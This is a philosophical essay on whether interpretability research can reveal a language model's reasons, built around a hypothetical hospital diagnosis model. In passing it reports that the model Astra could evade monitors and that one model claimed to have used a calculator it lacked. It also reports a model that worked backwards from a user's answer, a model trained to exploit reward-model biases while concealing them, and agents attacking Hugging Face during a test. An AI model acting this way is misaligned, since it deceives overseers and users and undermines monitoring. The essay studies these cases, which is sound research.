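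In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI concludes that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which it told Astra to evade them. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. Overall, Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions.

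Monitorability is different from faithfulness. If a model writes that it is going to copy the answers from a file, a monitor can detect the copying even if the rest of the model's argument is a rationalisation. If a model solves a problem without writing any intermediate steps, its text gives a monitor little evidence, but the model hasn't misstated its reasons. The results for Astra therefore suggest that its text contains less evidence about what drives its behaviour, but they don't show that the reasons it states are false more often.

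Astra also uses a looped transformer, which passes the vectors through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about its effect on Astra than about other companies extending the technique until humans couldn't follow a model's reasoning at all. The activations would still include every pass through the layers, so this wouldn't affect the determination claim, but an investigator would have less text to help her interpret the activations.

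### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried to trace such unwritten steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in 2024. They gave it the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have inferred that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between the two cities.

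The attribution graph suggested that the model used both a two-step route and a direct one. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also linked directly to "Austin". The researchers tested the two-step route by changing features in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely changed those for naming a capital. When the researchers instead inhibited the Texas features and activated California features, identified using a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

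The swap is better evidence than the inhibition, because damage to the model could easily have stopped it from saying "Austin" but was unlikely to make it name California's capital. The inhibition also did more than remove the features, since the researchers set them to a negative multiple of their normal values. In the scoring example with b at 1.5, removing the rash lowers the score from 3.5 to 1.5, and the model still diagnoses measles. Setting R to −1, a value no prompt produces, lowers the score to −0.5, and the diagnosis disappears. So the experiments show that the Texas features can determine the answer, but they don't measure how much those features contributed compared with the shortcut.

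*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, reports similar swaps in newer models. Its method, the Jacobian lens, assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction in the model's activations. On average over a thousand prompts, changing the activations along that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token, immediately or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active, though the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping that direction for the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such prompts with randomly chosen replacements, the swap produced the answer that fit the replacement 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

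The direction for "spider" might have worked only because it partly overlapped with the one for "8". To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests the model used the concept before computing the answer.

Whether "Texas" is a reason for the answer, rather than only a cause, depends partly on how general the connection is. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of "France" with that of "China" on prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. They then tested 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The right answer for the substituted concept ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.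 Most failures occurred where the original concept had been only weakly active along its own direction.

These results support Turri's account, since the model seems to have a stable habit of answering whatever question the prompt asks about the concept. The corrupted link between wilted lettuce and a Patriots win would not produce this pattern. Nobody tested whether the Texas features affect the answer because the model takes them to support it, so the results don't show that Ye's condition holds. They also don't show that the model represents the proposition that Dallas is in Texas, since it might represent only Texas and go straight from there to the capital.

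The names "Texas" and "spider" also involve some interpretation. Lindsey and colleagues labelled features by looking at texts that activated them, and grouped related ones by hand. One feature in the Texas group responds to texts about Texas law and government. They chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects of their interventions, so they couldn't adjust them to suit the results. The Jacobian lens labels a direction with the word it tends to make the model produce. For the measles model these methods could give different names, and which name is right depends on what gives a state its content. A state that responds to the doctor's note might make the model likely to write "rash", so the lens would label it "rash" even if the description of the patient's skin had no effect on it.

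### A diagnosis traced

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a case much like the hospital's. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. When asked which one other symptom to check for, the model answered "visual disturbances", a sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active although the prompt didn't contain the word. In the attribution graph, the pregnancy contributed most to these features, followed by the blood pressure.

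When the researchers inhibited the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely response became a question about decreased appetite. Decreased appetite is a symptom of bile system disorders, which the model had also represented as a possible diagnosis. The model's written rationale cited preeclampsia, so in this case the stated reason matched a cause that the researchers had found inside the model.

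The intervention tested the step from the suspected disease to the question about symptoms. Only the graph supports the claim that the pregnancy mattered more than the headache, which is the kind of claim the hospital would care about most. In another example, the model suggested asking a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath about chest pain. The graph didn't show whether the model had considered how chest pain would help distinguish his possible diagnoses. The researchers report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes.

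### Adding 36 and 59

A model's stated explanation sometimes doesn't match what researchers find inside it. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly gave 95 as the sum of 36 and 59. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got there, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. In the attribution graph for its answer, one set of features computed a rough sum of about 92, and another computed that the sum ended in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together these gave 95.

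The researchers suggest that the model learned to add through one process and to explain addition through another, and that its explanation imitates explanations in its training data. Like Lehrer's lawyer, the model can give a sound argument for its answer even though the argument seems to have played no part in producing it. Tolliver's theory might still count that argument as a basis for the answer, but a causal theory would not.

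But the explanation was right that the answer depended on 36 and 59, and that the 6 and the 9 determined the last digit. It was accurate about the information the model relied on but wrong about the intermediate conclusions, which on McCain's theory are the direct reasons for the answer. The evidence that the model didn't carry the 1 is also weaker than the evidence for the steps the researchers found, because an attribution graph can miss parts of the computation.

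The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is active in many texts that contain no explicit sum. One is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. This supports the feature's label and suggests a general method of addition rather than a memorised response to "36+59".

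### Working backwards from the user's answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku can't directly compute cos(23423). When Lindsey and colleagues gave it a problem that required this value, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. They found no sign of a calculation in their graph of the model's computation and concluded that it was probably guessing.

In another version, the user said he had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The problem required multiplying the cosine by 5, and the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the graph, it got this number by dividing the user's 4 by 5. Inhibiting the features for 4, 5 and division by 5 made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. A suggested answer didn't have this effect on an easier problem, which required the square root of 0.64,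 because the model always worked out correctly that the square root of 64 is 8.

Of all these cases, this one gives the best evidence that the model's operative reason was a consideration it didn't cite. The model used the user's 4 as a premise in a valid calculation of 0.8, and its conclusion changed appropriately when the premise did, so it is hard to see this as a deviant causal chain.

It is less clear what the 4 was a reason for. Someone who trusted the user could divide by 4 and honestly infer that the cosine must be 0.8, but someone who only wanted to agree with him could do the same division to decide what to write, without believing anything about the cosine. Lindsey and colleagues call this case motivated reasoning, which suggests the second interpretation, but the division would look the same in both. A researcher could check whether the model later uses 0.8 as the cosine when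 the user's answer is no longer at stake. On Leite's view, the model might have no reason at all, because the calculation it implied it had done doesn't explain the 0.8 and it hadn't taken a stand on the user's answer.

The graph also doesn't show why the model used the user's answer, because the method leaves out what made the attention steps draw on it. The researchers already had a clear guess about what they would find in this artificial example, and an investigator with no suspicion about a model's answer would have a harder task.

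### A hidden goal and a trained habit

Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model that Marks and others had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The training also penalised the model for mentioning these biases, so it did not reveal its motives when asked. One feature responded to texts that described the biases. It was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tested, but in only one of 100 when they presented the same text without the conversation format.

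The reward models supposedly gave higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Inhibiting the features related to the reward models' biases lowered the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. This is good evidence that information about these biases influenced the model's behaviour, although nothing in its output stated this.

The same model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient. The bias features promoted this answer only weakly. Features for ordinary cooking topics such as herbs had a stronger influence, and training had apparently linked them directly to "chocolate". Pushing the bias features to negative values changed the answer to "vegetables", but this again went further than removing them. The reward models' preference may have been one of the model's reasons for saying "chocolate". The direct link looks more like a habit left by training, since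 nothing in it represents chocolate as a good choice and herbs are not a reason to put chocolate in soup. But the link is stable, so on Turri's theory it might count as a cognitive trait, in which case the mention of soup would be the model's operative reason.

### Information a model uses without reporting it

A model may use information in one form and report it in another. In an experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read a question about the passage. When asked, the model said the language was French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it still noticed when the researchers had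 inserted a French sentence. The results were similar across eight passages.

The direction for "Spanish" was active in all of these tasks, even those where changing it made no difference. To continue in Spanish, the model must have used information about the passage's language in a form that the lens does not read. An investigator who saw only that the direction was active might mistakenly conclude that it was why the model continued in Spanish.

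A second experiment used passages whose lines were roughly equal in length. The model could continue these passages and break the lines in about the right place, even though the lens found no numbers in its activations. When the researchers asked how long a line was, the lens did find numbers, and the model answered "46". Swapping the numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65" but did not change where the model broke its lines.

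On a causal theory, the line length could still be a reason for breaking the line, because the model used information about it. It is less clear whether the model meets Leite's requirement that someone be able to express her reason. The model can give the length when asked, but it answers using a different state from the one it uses to break the line. Asking the model about the rash, as the hospital plans to do, might likewise lead it to represent something that played no part in the diagnosis, even if its answer happened to be right.

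The lens covers only concepts that a single token can express, and the researchers consider it approximate and incomplete. So when it doesn't detect a concept, the model may still be representing that concept in a way that doesn't correspond to any word.

### Training models to describe their own computation

Training might help models describe their own workings better. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used existing interpretability methods to produce the correct answers, then trained models to predict them. In one task, the model predicted what patching the activations would do. In another, it predicted whether removing a hint such as "Hint: B" from a multiple-choice question would change the answer, and to what.

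They also tested for privileged access, which they define as a model's ability, after training, to explain its own computation more accurately than other models can after the same training. The table gives the percentage of completely correct predictions about Qwen3-8B:

| Model making the predictions | Effect of a patch | Effect of removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
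| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

Without training, Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint cases, although the researchers had chosen questions so that the hint changed the answer about half the time. Training helped a great deal, and helped Qwen more than Llama.

A third task suggests that this advantage isn't really self-knowledge. The models described what activates a given feature of Llama-3.1-8B, and another model scored how closely the descriptions matched existing labels. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. But two models closely related to Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.0 and 77.1, so they described its features as well as it did. A person, by contrast, usually knows her own reasons better than her sister could. Li and colleagues think a model describes another model's features better when the two models' activations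 are more similar.

In testing, the trained model's descriptions predicted features' activity slightly better than the existing labels it had learned from, which Li and colleagues attribute to errors in those labels. The hint task was also much simpler than explaining a chain of thought, because it concerned only the model's next token. The explanations came from a trained copy of the model, while the original model they described was left unchanged.

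In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) argues that a test of explanation should be able to exclude a system that predicts people's choices and attaches plausible reasons to them without knowing why anyone chose as they did. Wang's standard concerns language models that explain human decisions, but it also helps in judging these results. Li and colleagues' comparison comes close to meeting it for the hint task, since Llama's performance shows how well a model can do by learning Qwen's habits from outside. Qwen's lead of 25 percentage points is hard to explain unless Qwen draws on something its own computation makes available.

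Even perfect predictions of this kind could mislead the hospital. If either the rash or the note alone were enough for the diagnosis, the model would correctly predict that removing either one would not change the diagnosis, and a doctor might wrongly conclude that it had relied on neither. The researchers could train it to predict changes in its confidence, or the effects of removing several things at once, but they would first have to decide which of these effects count as reliance.

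## Whether behaviour or mechanism decides what a model's reasons are

Suppose the hospital could predict its model's answer to any prompt, including prompts that leave out the rash, the note or both. Some philosophers would say that it then had everything it needed to work out the model's reasons, on the view that a system's reasons are whatever makes the best sense of its behaviour. Others think that two systems could give the same answer to every prompt and still have different reasons, because they reach their answers in different ways. Still others deny that such programs have reasons at all.

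### Interpreting a stranger

Interpretivism is the view that a system's beliefs and reasons are the ones that the best overall interpretation assigns to it. Davidson, who argued in 1963 that reasons must be causes, later developed its best-known version. He described a "radical interpreter" who meets a speaker of an unknown language. She can observe the speaker's surroundings and which sentences he accepts as true. If he accepts a certain sentence whenever it rains, she can guess that it means "it is raining", but only by assuming that he is usually right about the weather. Otherwise the sentence might mean "it is dry", and he might be wrong every time.

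Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. According to *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), Davidson also thought that isolated "beliefs" that didn't fit together wouldn't be beliefs. So he regarded charity as more than a useful guess about something hidden in the speaker's head. He thought a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker believes.

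Lewis's interpreter knows every physical fact about Karl, including the state of each of his neurons, whereas Davidson's works from what anyone could observe. Lewis's principle of charity was different too. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that he wanted the interpreter to attribute even the errors we would have made with Karl's evidence and training. If a model had learned from textbooks that were wrong about measles, Lewis's interpreter should expect it to believe their errors.

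Interpretivism makes reasons depend on behaviour, but this alone doesn't conflict with the determination claim. The probabilities that a model gives to its next token, on every possible prompt, are part of its internal computation, so internal duplicates respond alike to every prompt. If an interpretation had to fit only these responses, duplicates would have the same reasons, even though the mechanism behind the responses wouldn't matter. The difficulty is that interpreters also use facts from outside the computation. Davidson's interpreter needs to see whether it is raining, and Lewis's needs to know how Karl was trained.

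An interpretivist also has to account for the woman who left the party for only one of her two reasons, although both make sense of her leaving. The interpretivist can reply that the two reasons don't make equal sense of everything else she does, since someone who leaves because she is tired would also leave parties that the man didn't attend. For the hospital, this means looking at prompts that include the rash or the note but not both.

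### Giving reasons without knowing any neuroscience

People explain their decisions without knowing what their neurons are doing, and others accept the explanations. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, uses this fact to defend much of explainable AI, a field that tries to explain the outputs of systems too complex to follow step by step. He imagines a town council that bans tall buildings. To explain the ban, the council could scan its members' brains before the vote, but it would be more useful to report that most members wanted to preserve the town's parks and believed the ban would protect them.

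A story in Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, shows how little the equivalent of a brain scan might help. Lucie's bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network gave her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her the network's roughly 150,000 connections and lets her watch the numbers pass through them. She still can't tell whether the problem was her low income, her late credit card payments, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. (Cappelen and Dever's own solution is that the network's surroundings and history help to fix what its states mean.)

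Zerilli suggests that we explain such a system by taking what Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. We treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do what such an agent ought to do. To predict a chess computer's next move, for example, we can assume that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, then look for good moves. This is much easier than following millions of lines of code. On Dennett's view, if the strategy reliably works, we can simply say that the system has those beliefs and desires.

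Zerilli applies this to a network that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Its beliefs would include the facts it receives about a prisoner and general rules it has learned, such as that anyone over 21 whose offence rates above 8 on a ten-point scale is high-risk. That rule wouldn't put an 18-year-old with an offence rated 7 in the high-risk group. The rules needn't describe the network's actual calculations, as long as they match what it does. They would still let the prisoner object if one of them was unlawful.

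Zerilli says that to know why someone did something, we must know which factors were "in fact operative", which he explains as the factors from which we could reliably predict the same outcome again. This is the weak point in his argument, because factors can predict an outcome without having influenced it. He mentions a finding about an American risk assessment tool that uses 137 variables but whose output can be predicted from just a person's age and number of previous convictions. This doesn't show that the tool relied on those two, since it might have used other variables that correlate with them.

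An interpreter could misread the hospital's model in the same way. Suppose the rash and the note are both present or both absent in 95 of every 100 patients, and the model always follows the note. Someone who thinks it follows the rash will predict its answer correctly 95% of the time. Zerilli asks only that an explanation's accuracy be well above chance and no worse than that of explanations of human decisions, so this false explanation might pass. But he also says explanations should work for unfamiliar inputs, and testing the model on patients like the other five, who have only one of the two cues, would expose the error. The intentional stance can therefore give the right answer, but only with deliberately chosen tests.

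Another objection is that people's explanations affect their later behaviour, whereas explanations of AI systems don't affect the systems. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues that people who give a reason for a decision often go on to think and act in ways that confirm it, and that human decisions are therefore less opaque than the comparison with AI suggests. For example, a doctor who says she diagnosed measles because of the rash has some incentive to check rashes carefully from then on. A separate program that explains a credit score has no such effect on the network that produced the score. Language models are an intermediate case, because a model's explanation stays in the conversation and can influence its later answers. But as Herrmann and Levinstein note, a new conversation starts with no memory of the last one.

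Investigators already use behaviour to interpret models' reasons in serious incidents. After OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the test's scorer worked, not by stealing its answers.

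An interpretivist could accept METR's conclusion as a claim about the agents' actual reasons if no other interpretation made better sense of what they did. Someone who thinks that mechanism decides would treat it as a well-supported guess about what was happening inside them. The two motives would lead to many of the same actions, but we could distinguish them if, say, an agent kept investigating the scorer after it had obtained the answers. The agents' written reasoning is also useful evidence, although models sometimes write down reasons that didn't produce their behaviour.

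### The lookup-table machine

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that behaves intelligently in conversation but, he argued, has no intelligence. There are only finitely many sensible conversations of a limited length, so Block imagined a computer that stored them all. Whenever someone typed a line, the computer would find the conversation so far in its memory and print the next line. It could discuss any subject this way without working out what to say.

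Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, uses Block's machine to argue against judging a model's intelligence only by its answers. He mainly criticises a 2023 study in which Microsoft researchers gave GPT-4 tasks inspired by the psychology of intelligence and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. He argues that we can trust such tests with children because we know that children's brains resemble adults' brains. Without a similar resemblance, a language model's good answers might come from intelligence or from some form of mimicry, so we need to look inside the model.

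In the measles example, with b at 1.5, the formula 2R + 3N − b gives only four possible scores. A second program could store these scores in a lookup table. Both programs would give the same output for every prompt, so an interpretation based only on behaviour would have to attribute the same reasons to both.

McCain's causal theory may give them the same reasons too. If the only variables are the two cues and the score, removing the rash lowers the score in both programs, and the rash is a direct and an actual cause in both. So a causal theory doesn't necessarily require looking at the mechanism. But changing the 2 in the first program's formula changes both scores that involve a rash, whereas changing the second program's stored score for the two cues together changes only that score. The first program has a single way of responding to rashes, which looks like the sort of habit Turri has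 in mind. The second has separate entries that happen to agree, and no state in it stands for the rash apart from the rest of the prompt.

Nobody could build a lookup table that matched a real language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible 20-token prompts, and the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. A model that answers unfamiliar questions well must therefore use a method that needs far less storage than a complete table. An interpretivist could say that behaviour is good enough evidence of reasoning in practice. But identical behaviour still doesn't guarantee identical reasoning, as Block's machine shows, and a real model could use shortcuts that also need far less storage.

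Grzankowski's example of a shortcut is Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic about a century ago by tapping his hoof. Hans was responding to unintended cues from the people around him. Researchers discovered this without examining his brain. They varied who was present, what he could see and whether the questioner knew the answer, and found that he succeeded only when the questioner knew it. The hospital could test its model in the same way, by including notes from doctors who had guessed wrong. Grzankowski admits that this part of the story supports the researchers he criticises, since better observation of behaviour was enough to solve the problem.

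### Acting because of what a state means

Grzankowski thinks that intelligence also requires a system to process its internal states because of what they mean. In Fred Dretske's example, a soprano's singing shatters a glass. The word she sings means "love", but the glass would have shattered whatever the word meant. A state in a model might likewise be about the rash and cause the diagnosis without its meaning making any difference.

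Dretske answers by distinguishing two kinds of cause. When a room gets cold, a metal strip in the thermostat bends and turns on the boiler. The cold is the triggering cause. Bending turns on the boiler because an engineer connected the strip to it, and the engineer did so because the strip's shape indicates the temperature. This is the structuring cause. The engineer supplied the meaning in the thermostat, but an animal's inner state can get its meaning through learning. When an animal learns to reach for fruit, an inner state may come to control reaching because it indicates fruit and reaching then brings a reward. Dretske thought that the state comes to represent the fruit in this way, and that what it represents explains what the animal does.

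Grzankowski suggests that training could do the same for a language model. Suppose a state in the hospital's model was active when texts described a certain rash, and training linked that state to "measles" because those texts usually mentioned the disease later. The state would then contribute to the diagnosis because of what it indicates. This partly explains how a cause could also be a reason.

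But this argument for looking inside the model doesn't fully support inferring its reasons from the inside alone, because it also depends on why training strengthened a link, which is a fact about the past. A second model could be internally identical but have the link only because of a copying error. On Dretske's account, what the state indicates would explain the diagnosis only in the model that learned the link.

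### What a belief would look like inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein also recommend looking inside, mainly because they think that the usual ways of measuring belief don't work on language models. With people, we can set up payments so that they expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. Suppose a doctor announces a probability x that a patient has measles, and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the patient has it and 1 − x² dollars if not. If she thinks the probability is 0.8, she expects to earn 84 cents by announcing 0.8, but only 80 cents by announcing 1 and 75 cents by announcing 0.5. A language model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about it.

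They also argued in 2024 that language models provide too little behaviour to interpret, because the models only produce text and don't plan far ahead. This reason has become weaker, since the agents METR investigated carried out a long series of actions together, which gives an interpreter much more behaviour to interpret than a single diagnosis does. But the other half of the argument still holds, because researchers can read and change any number in a model's network and can't do this with a brain.

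Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for a representation inside a model to count as a belief. Applied to the hospital's model, they would be roughly as follows:

- Accuracy: the model mostly represents claims as true when they are true, at least on subjects that it should know about.
- Coherence: if it represents "the patient has a rash" as true, it represents "the patient has no rash" as false, and rewording either claim makes no difference.
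- Uniformity: it represents truth in the same way whether the subject is rashes, cities or arithmetic.
- Use: it uses these representations to decide what to write.

A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. The more fully it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

High accuracy doesn't show that a probe detects truth, as Herrmann and Levinstein found when they tested an earlier method. Other researchers had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. The probes did well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", but the test statements contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added some, accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently learned something that merely correlated with truth in the original statements. Even a probe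 that passed this test might be detecting what most Westerners believe, or what is easy to check online.

Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that their accuracy and coherence conditions closely resemble Davidson's principle of charity. They also want the representation to be useful to the people who study the model, so whether it counts as a belief depends partly on those people. Their conditions are therefore standards for interpreting the model using evidence from inside it, rather than a purely mechanical test for beliefs.

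The conditions concern beliefs, and a model could satisfy all of them without basing its diagnosis on the rash. It might use its belief about the rash only to describe the patient's symptoms in a letter. The hospital would still have to show that the model used that belief to reach this diagnosis.

### Believing something or only going along with it

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that internal methods are too fragile to reveal beliefs, desires and intentions. They concede that newer research has overcome many of the problems with negation. Their main concern is that several kinds of mental state could fit the same internal evidence.

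Friedman and Duede's example is the difference between believing a claim and accepting it, which they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, perhaps without believing it. A doctor who isn't convinced that a patient has measles might accept the diagnosis when deciding whether to isolate him, because it would be dangerous to be wrong. Her acceptance depends on the stakes, whereas a belief changes with the evidence and not with the practical situation. A state of mere acceptance could still influence what a model writes, occur across many subjects and fit reasonably well with the model's other states. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes could distinguish it from belief.

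If the model accepts the doctor's diagnosis only because she asked for help with a letter, the hospital can't assume it would answer the same way when asked for its own opinion. To find out, Friedman and Duede would vary the practical stakes and the evidence separately and see how the model responds. More generally, they recommend studying models across different kinds of conversation, with different tools, instructions and amounts of earlier text.

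They support this with research on weakly electric fish, which change the electric fields they produce to avoid interfering with one another. Researchers first studied this response with signals applied across the whole fish. When they watched the fish hunting, they realised that prey produce signals covering only a small area. They then applied such signals and found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

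This is a problem for the recoverability claim but not for the determination claim, because an investigator who has a model's weights can run it in any conversation but can't try all 10^94 prompts. The weights don't come with a list of the important ones, so she would have to choose prompts using what she knows about doctors and hospitals. If the model had an unusual use that nobody had told her about, she might never run the conversation that showed whether it believed something or only accepted it.

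In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France, and infer what else must be true of its mind. According to Friedman and Duede, they argue that findings about a model's mechanisms are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting its mental states. Cappelen and Dever imagine a "Chomsky module" that constrains how a brain behaves without being directly involved in its neural circuits. Researchers who recorded only neurons firing would never find the module, but couldn't explain the brain without it.

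The example is less convincing for a transformer. Its weights and activations, together with the prompt, fix the probability of every possible next token, so there is nowhere else for such a module to be. A researcher who looked at one component at a time might miss it, but a complete record of the computation would include it. Friedman and Duede want observations of behaviour to guide mechanistic research, and that seems like the right method whatever reasons turn out to be.

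### Whether a model has reasons at all

Schmidt and Baum want explanations in terms of reasons because, they argue, someone who makes a decision with the help of an AI system can be responsible for it only if she can get an explanation of the system's recommendation. This matters most when she disagrees with the system. If a doctor thinks a patient has an allergy and the model gives a different diagnosis, she needs to know what the model based its diagnosis on, so that she can judge whether it detected something she missed. In a later talk, *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its own reasons. They start from the premise that we use such systems because they work so well for us.

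Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, replies to both Zerilli and this group. He argues that such explanations fail under both main kinds of theory of what a reason explanation is. One kind appeals to causes or dispositions. Graff thinks having a reason involves a normative attitude (roughly, treating something as counting in favour of a decision), and that it is unclear how a machine learning model's causal states could amount to one. The other kind requires an explanation to show the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. Whoever gives the explanation should be able to answer further questions about why the decision-maker thought the reason was a good one, which assumes that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff denies that black-box models and the methods for explaining them meet these conditions.

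The first half of Graff's argument depends on a disputed view of reasons. Ye and Neta would agree that a person must regard her reason as supporting her belief, but McCain and Turri don't require this. If McCain and Turri are right, a cause of the right kind is enough. The second half works well against the network behind Lucie's credit score, since it can't explain why her income matters. It is harder to apply to a language model, which can answer such questions at length. Graff could reply that answers only help if they are accurate, and models have misdescribed their own computations even when the result was correct.

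Babic, Cohen and Savulescu start from a similar distinction but conclude that a model can be trusted if people can justify it, even if nobody can explain it. They argue that an effective explanation of an algorithm's decision would need to supply motivating reasons, which it can't do, whereas a justification needs only normative reasons. Such a justification might be enough for deciding whether to buy a diagnostic system with a good record, but it isn't enough for a second opinion, because a model that always copies the doctor will seem reliable as long as she is usually right.

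*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* argues from two experiments that language models' outputs lack proper basing. In one, a model chose settings to make programs run faster and explained why each choice should help. Its choices helped 72% of the time, but its explanations matched the measurements only 41% of the time. In the other, it adjusted the settings for training a neural network. Its explanations were right 90% of the time, but its changes helped only 60% of the time.

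These percentages don't show whether the model acted on its explanations, because an action based on a correct diagnosis can still fail. In one of the paper's examples, the model correctly said that a new training method had made the network's gradients (the numbers that determine how training adjusts the weights) unstable. The model then limited their size, and the network's error rose from 0.77 to 1.17. The remedy failed, but it was a sensible response to that diagnosis, which suggests that the model chose it for that reason. A better test would change the diagnosis in the model's text, or the internal state behind it, and see whether the model then chose a different remedy.

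Chalmers's generalized attitudes, which don't require a mind, let us avoid part of this dispute. We could similarly say that the model has a generalized reason, which doesn't require a mind either, when one such attitude helps to produce another.

Graff could accept all of this and still say that these aren't reasons. A thermostat turns on the boiler because it represents the room as cold, but it doesn't regard the cold as a good reason to do so. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what to call a reason. The thin sense of "reason" is enough if the hospital only wants to know whether the diagnosis depended on the rash.

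The choice of word can still have consequences. Graff warns that talk of reasons may lead people to expect too much of a system and rely on it too heavily. A doctor who hears that the rash was the model's reason for a diagnosis may assume the model would drop the diagnosis if a new medicine turned out to have caused the rash. A generalized reason doesn't guarantee this, so the hospital would need to check.

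### One computation with two interpretations

Even complete information about a system might not single out one interpretation of it. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, traces this problem to W. V. O. Quine and Davidson. Several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires might make equally good sense of all of a system's behaviour and internal organisation. If so, there may be no unique list of attitudes for Chalmers's thought logging to record, and according to the abstract, the log would depend on the interpreter's choices.

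The scoring formula 2R + 3N − b shows how this can happen. Suppose the model treats the cues as evidence that multiplies the odds of measles, by about 7 for the rash (e²) and about 20 for the note (e³). With b at 1.5, the model outputs "measles" whenever the cues add up to more than 1.5. An interpreter can explain the 1.5 in two ways. The model may start with even odds of measles but require strong evidence before giving that answer. Or it may start with low odds of measles and, after weighing the cues, give whichever answer is more probable.

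| | Cautious model | Model that thinks measles is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of measles with neither cue | 50% | 18% |
| Probability with the rash only | 88% | 62% |
| Probability with the note only | 95% | 82% |
| Probability with both | 99% | 97% |
| Probability needed to answer "measles" | 82% | 50% |

Both interpretations describe the same calculation and predict the same answer in every case, but they give different reasons why the model requires a positive amount of evidence. On the first, the model treats a false alarm as about four and a half times as bad as a missed case. On the second, it treats false alarms as no worse than missed cases and requires the evidence because the disease is rare. The computation contains only the number 1.5, with no separate terms for a belief about how rare the disease is and a preference between the two kinds of error.

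A real language model would provide more evidence. The hospital could ask it how common measles is, or tell it that there was an outbreak and see what changed. If an investigator found that the model computes the threshold from two separate states, one that responds to news of outbreaks and another that responds to instructions about false alarms, that would be a good reason to prefer one interpretation. But the model's answers and states need interpreting too, and the evidence may not leave exactly one interpretation. This is compatible with the determination claim as long as the same interpretations remain for every internal duplicate. It may not affect the hospital's original question either, since both interpretations give the same account of how much the rash and the note contributed.

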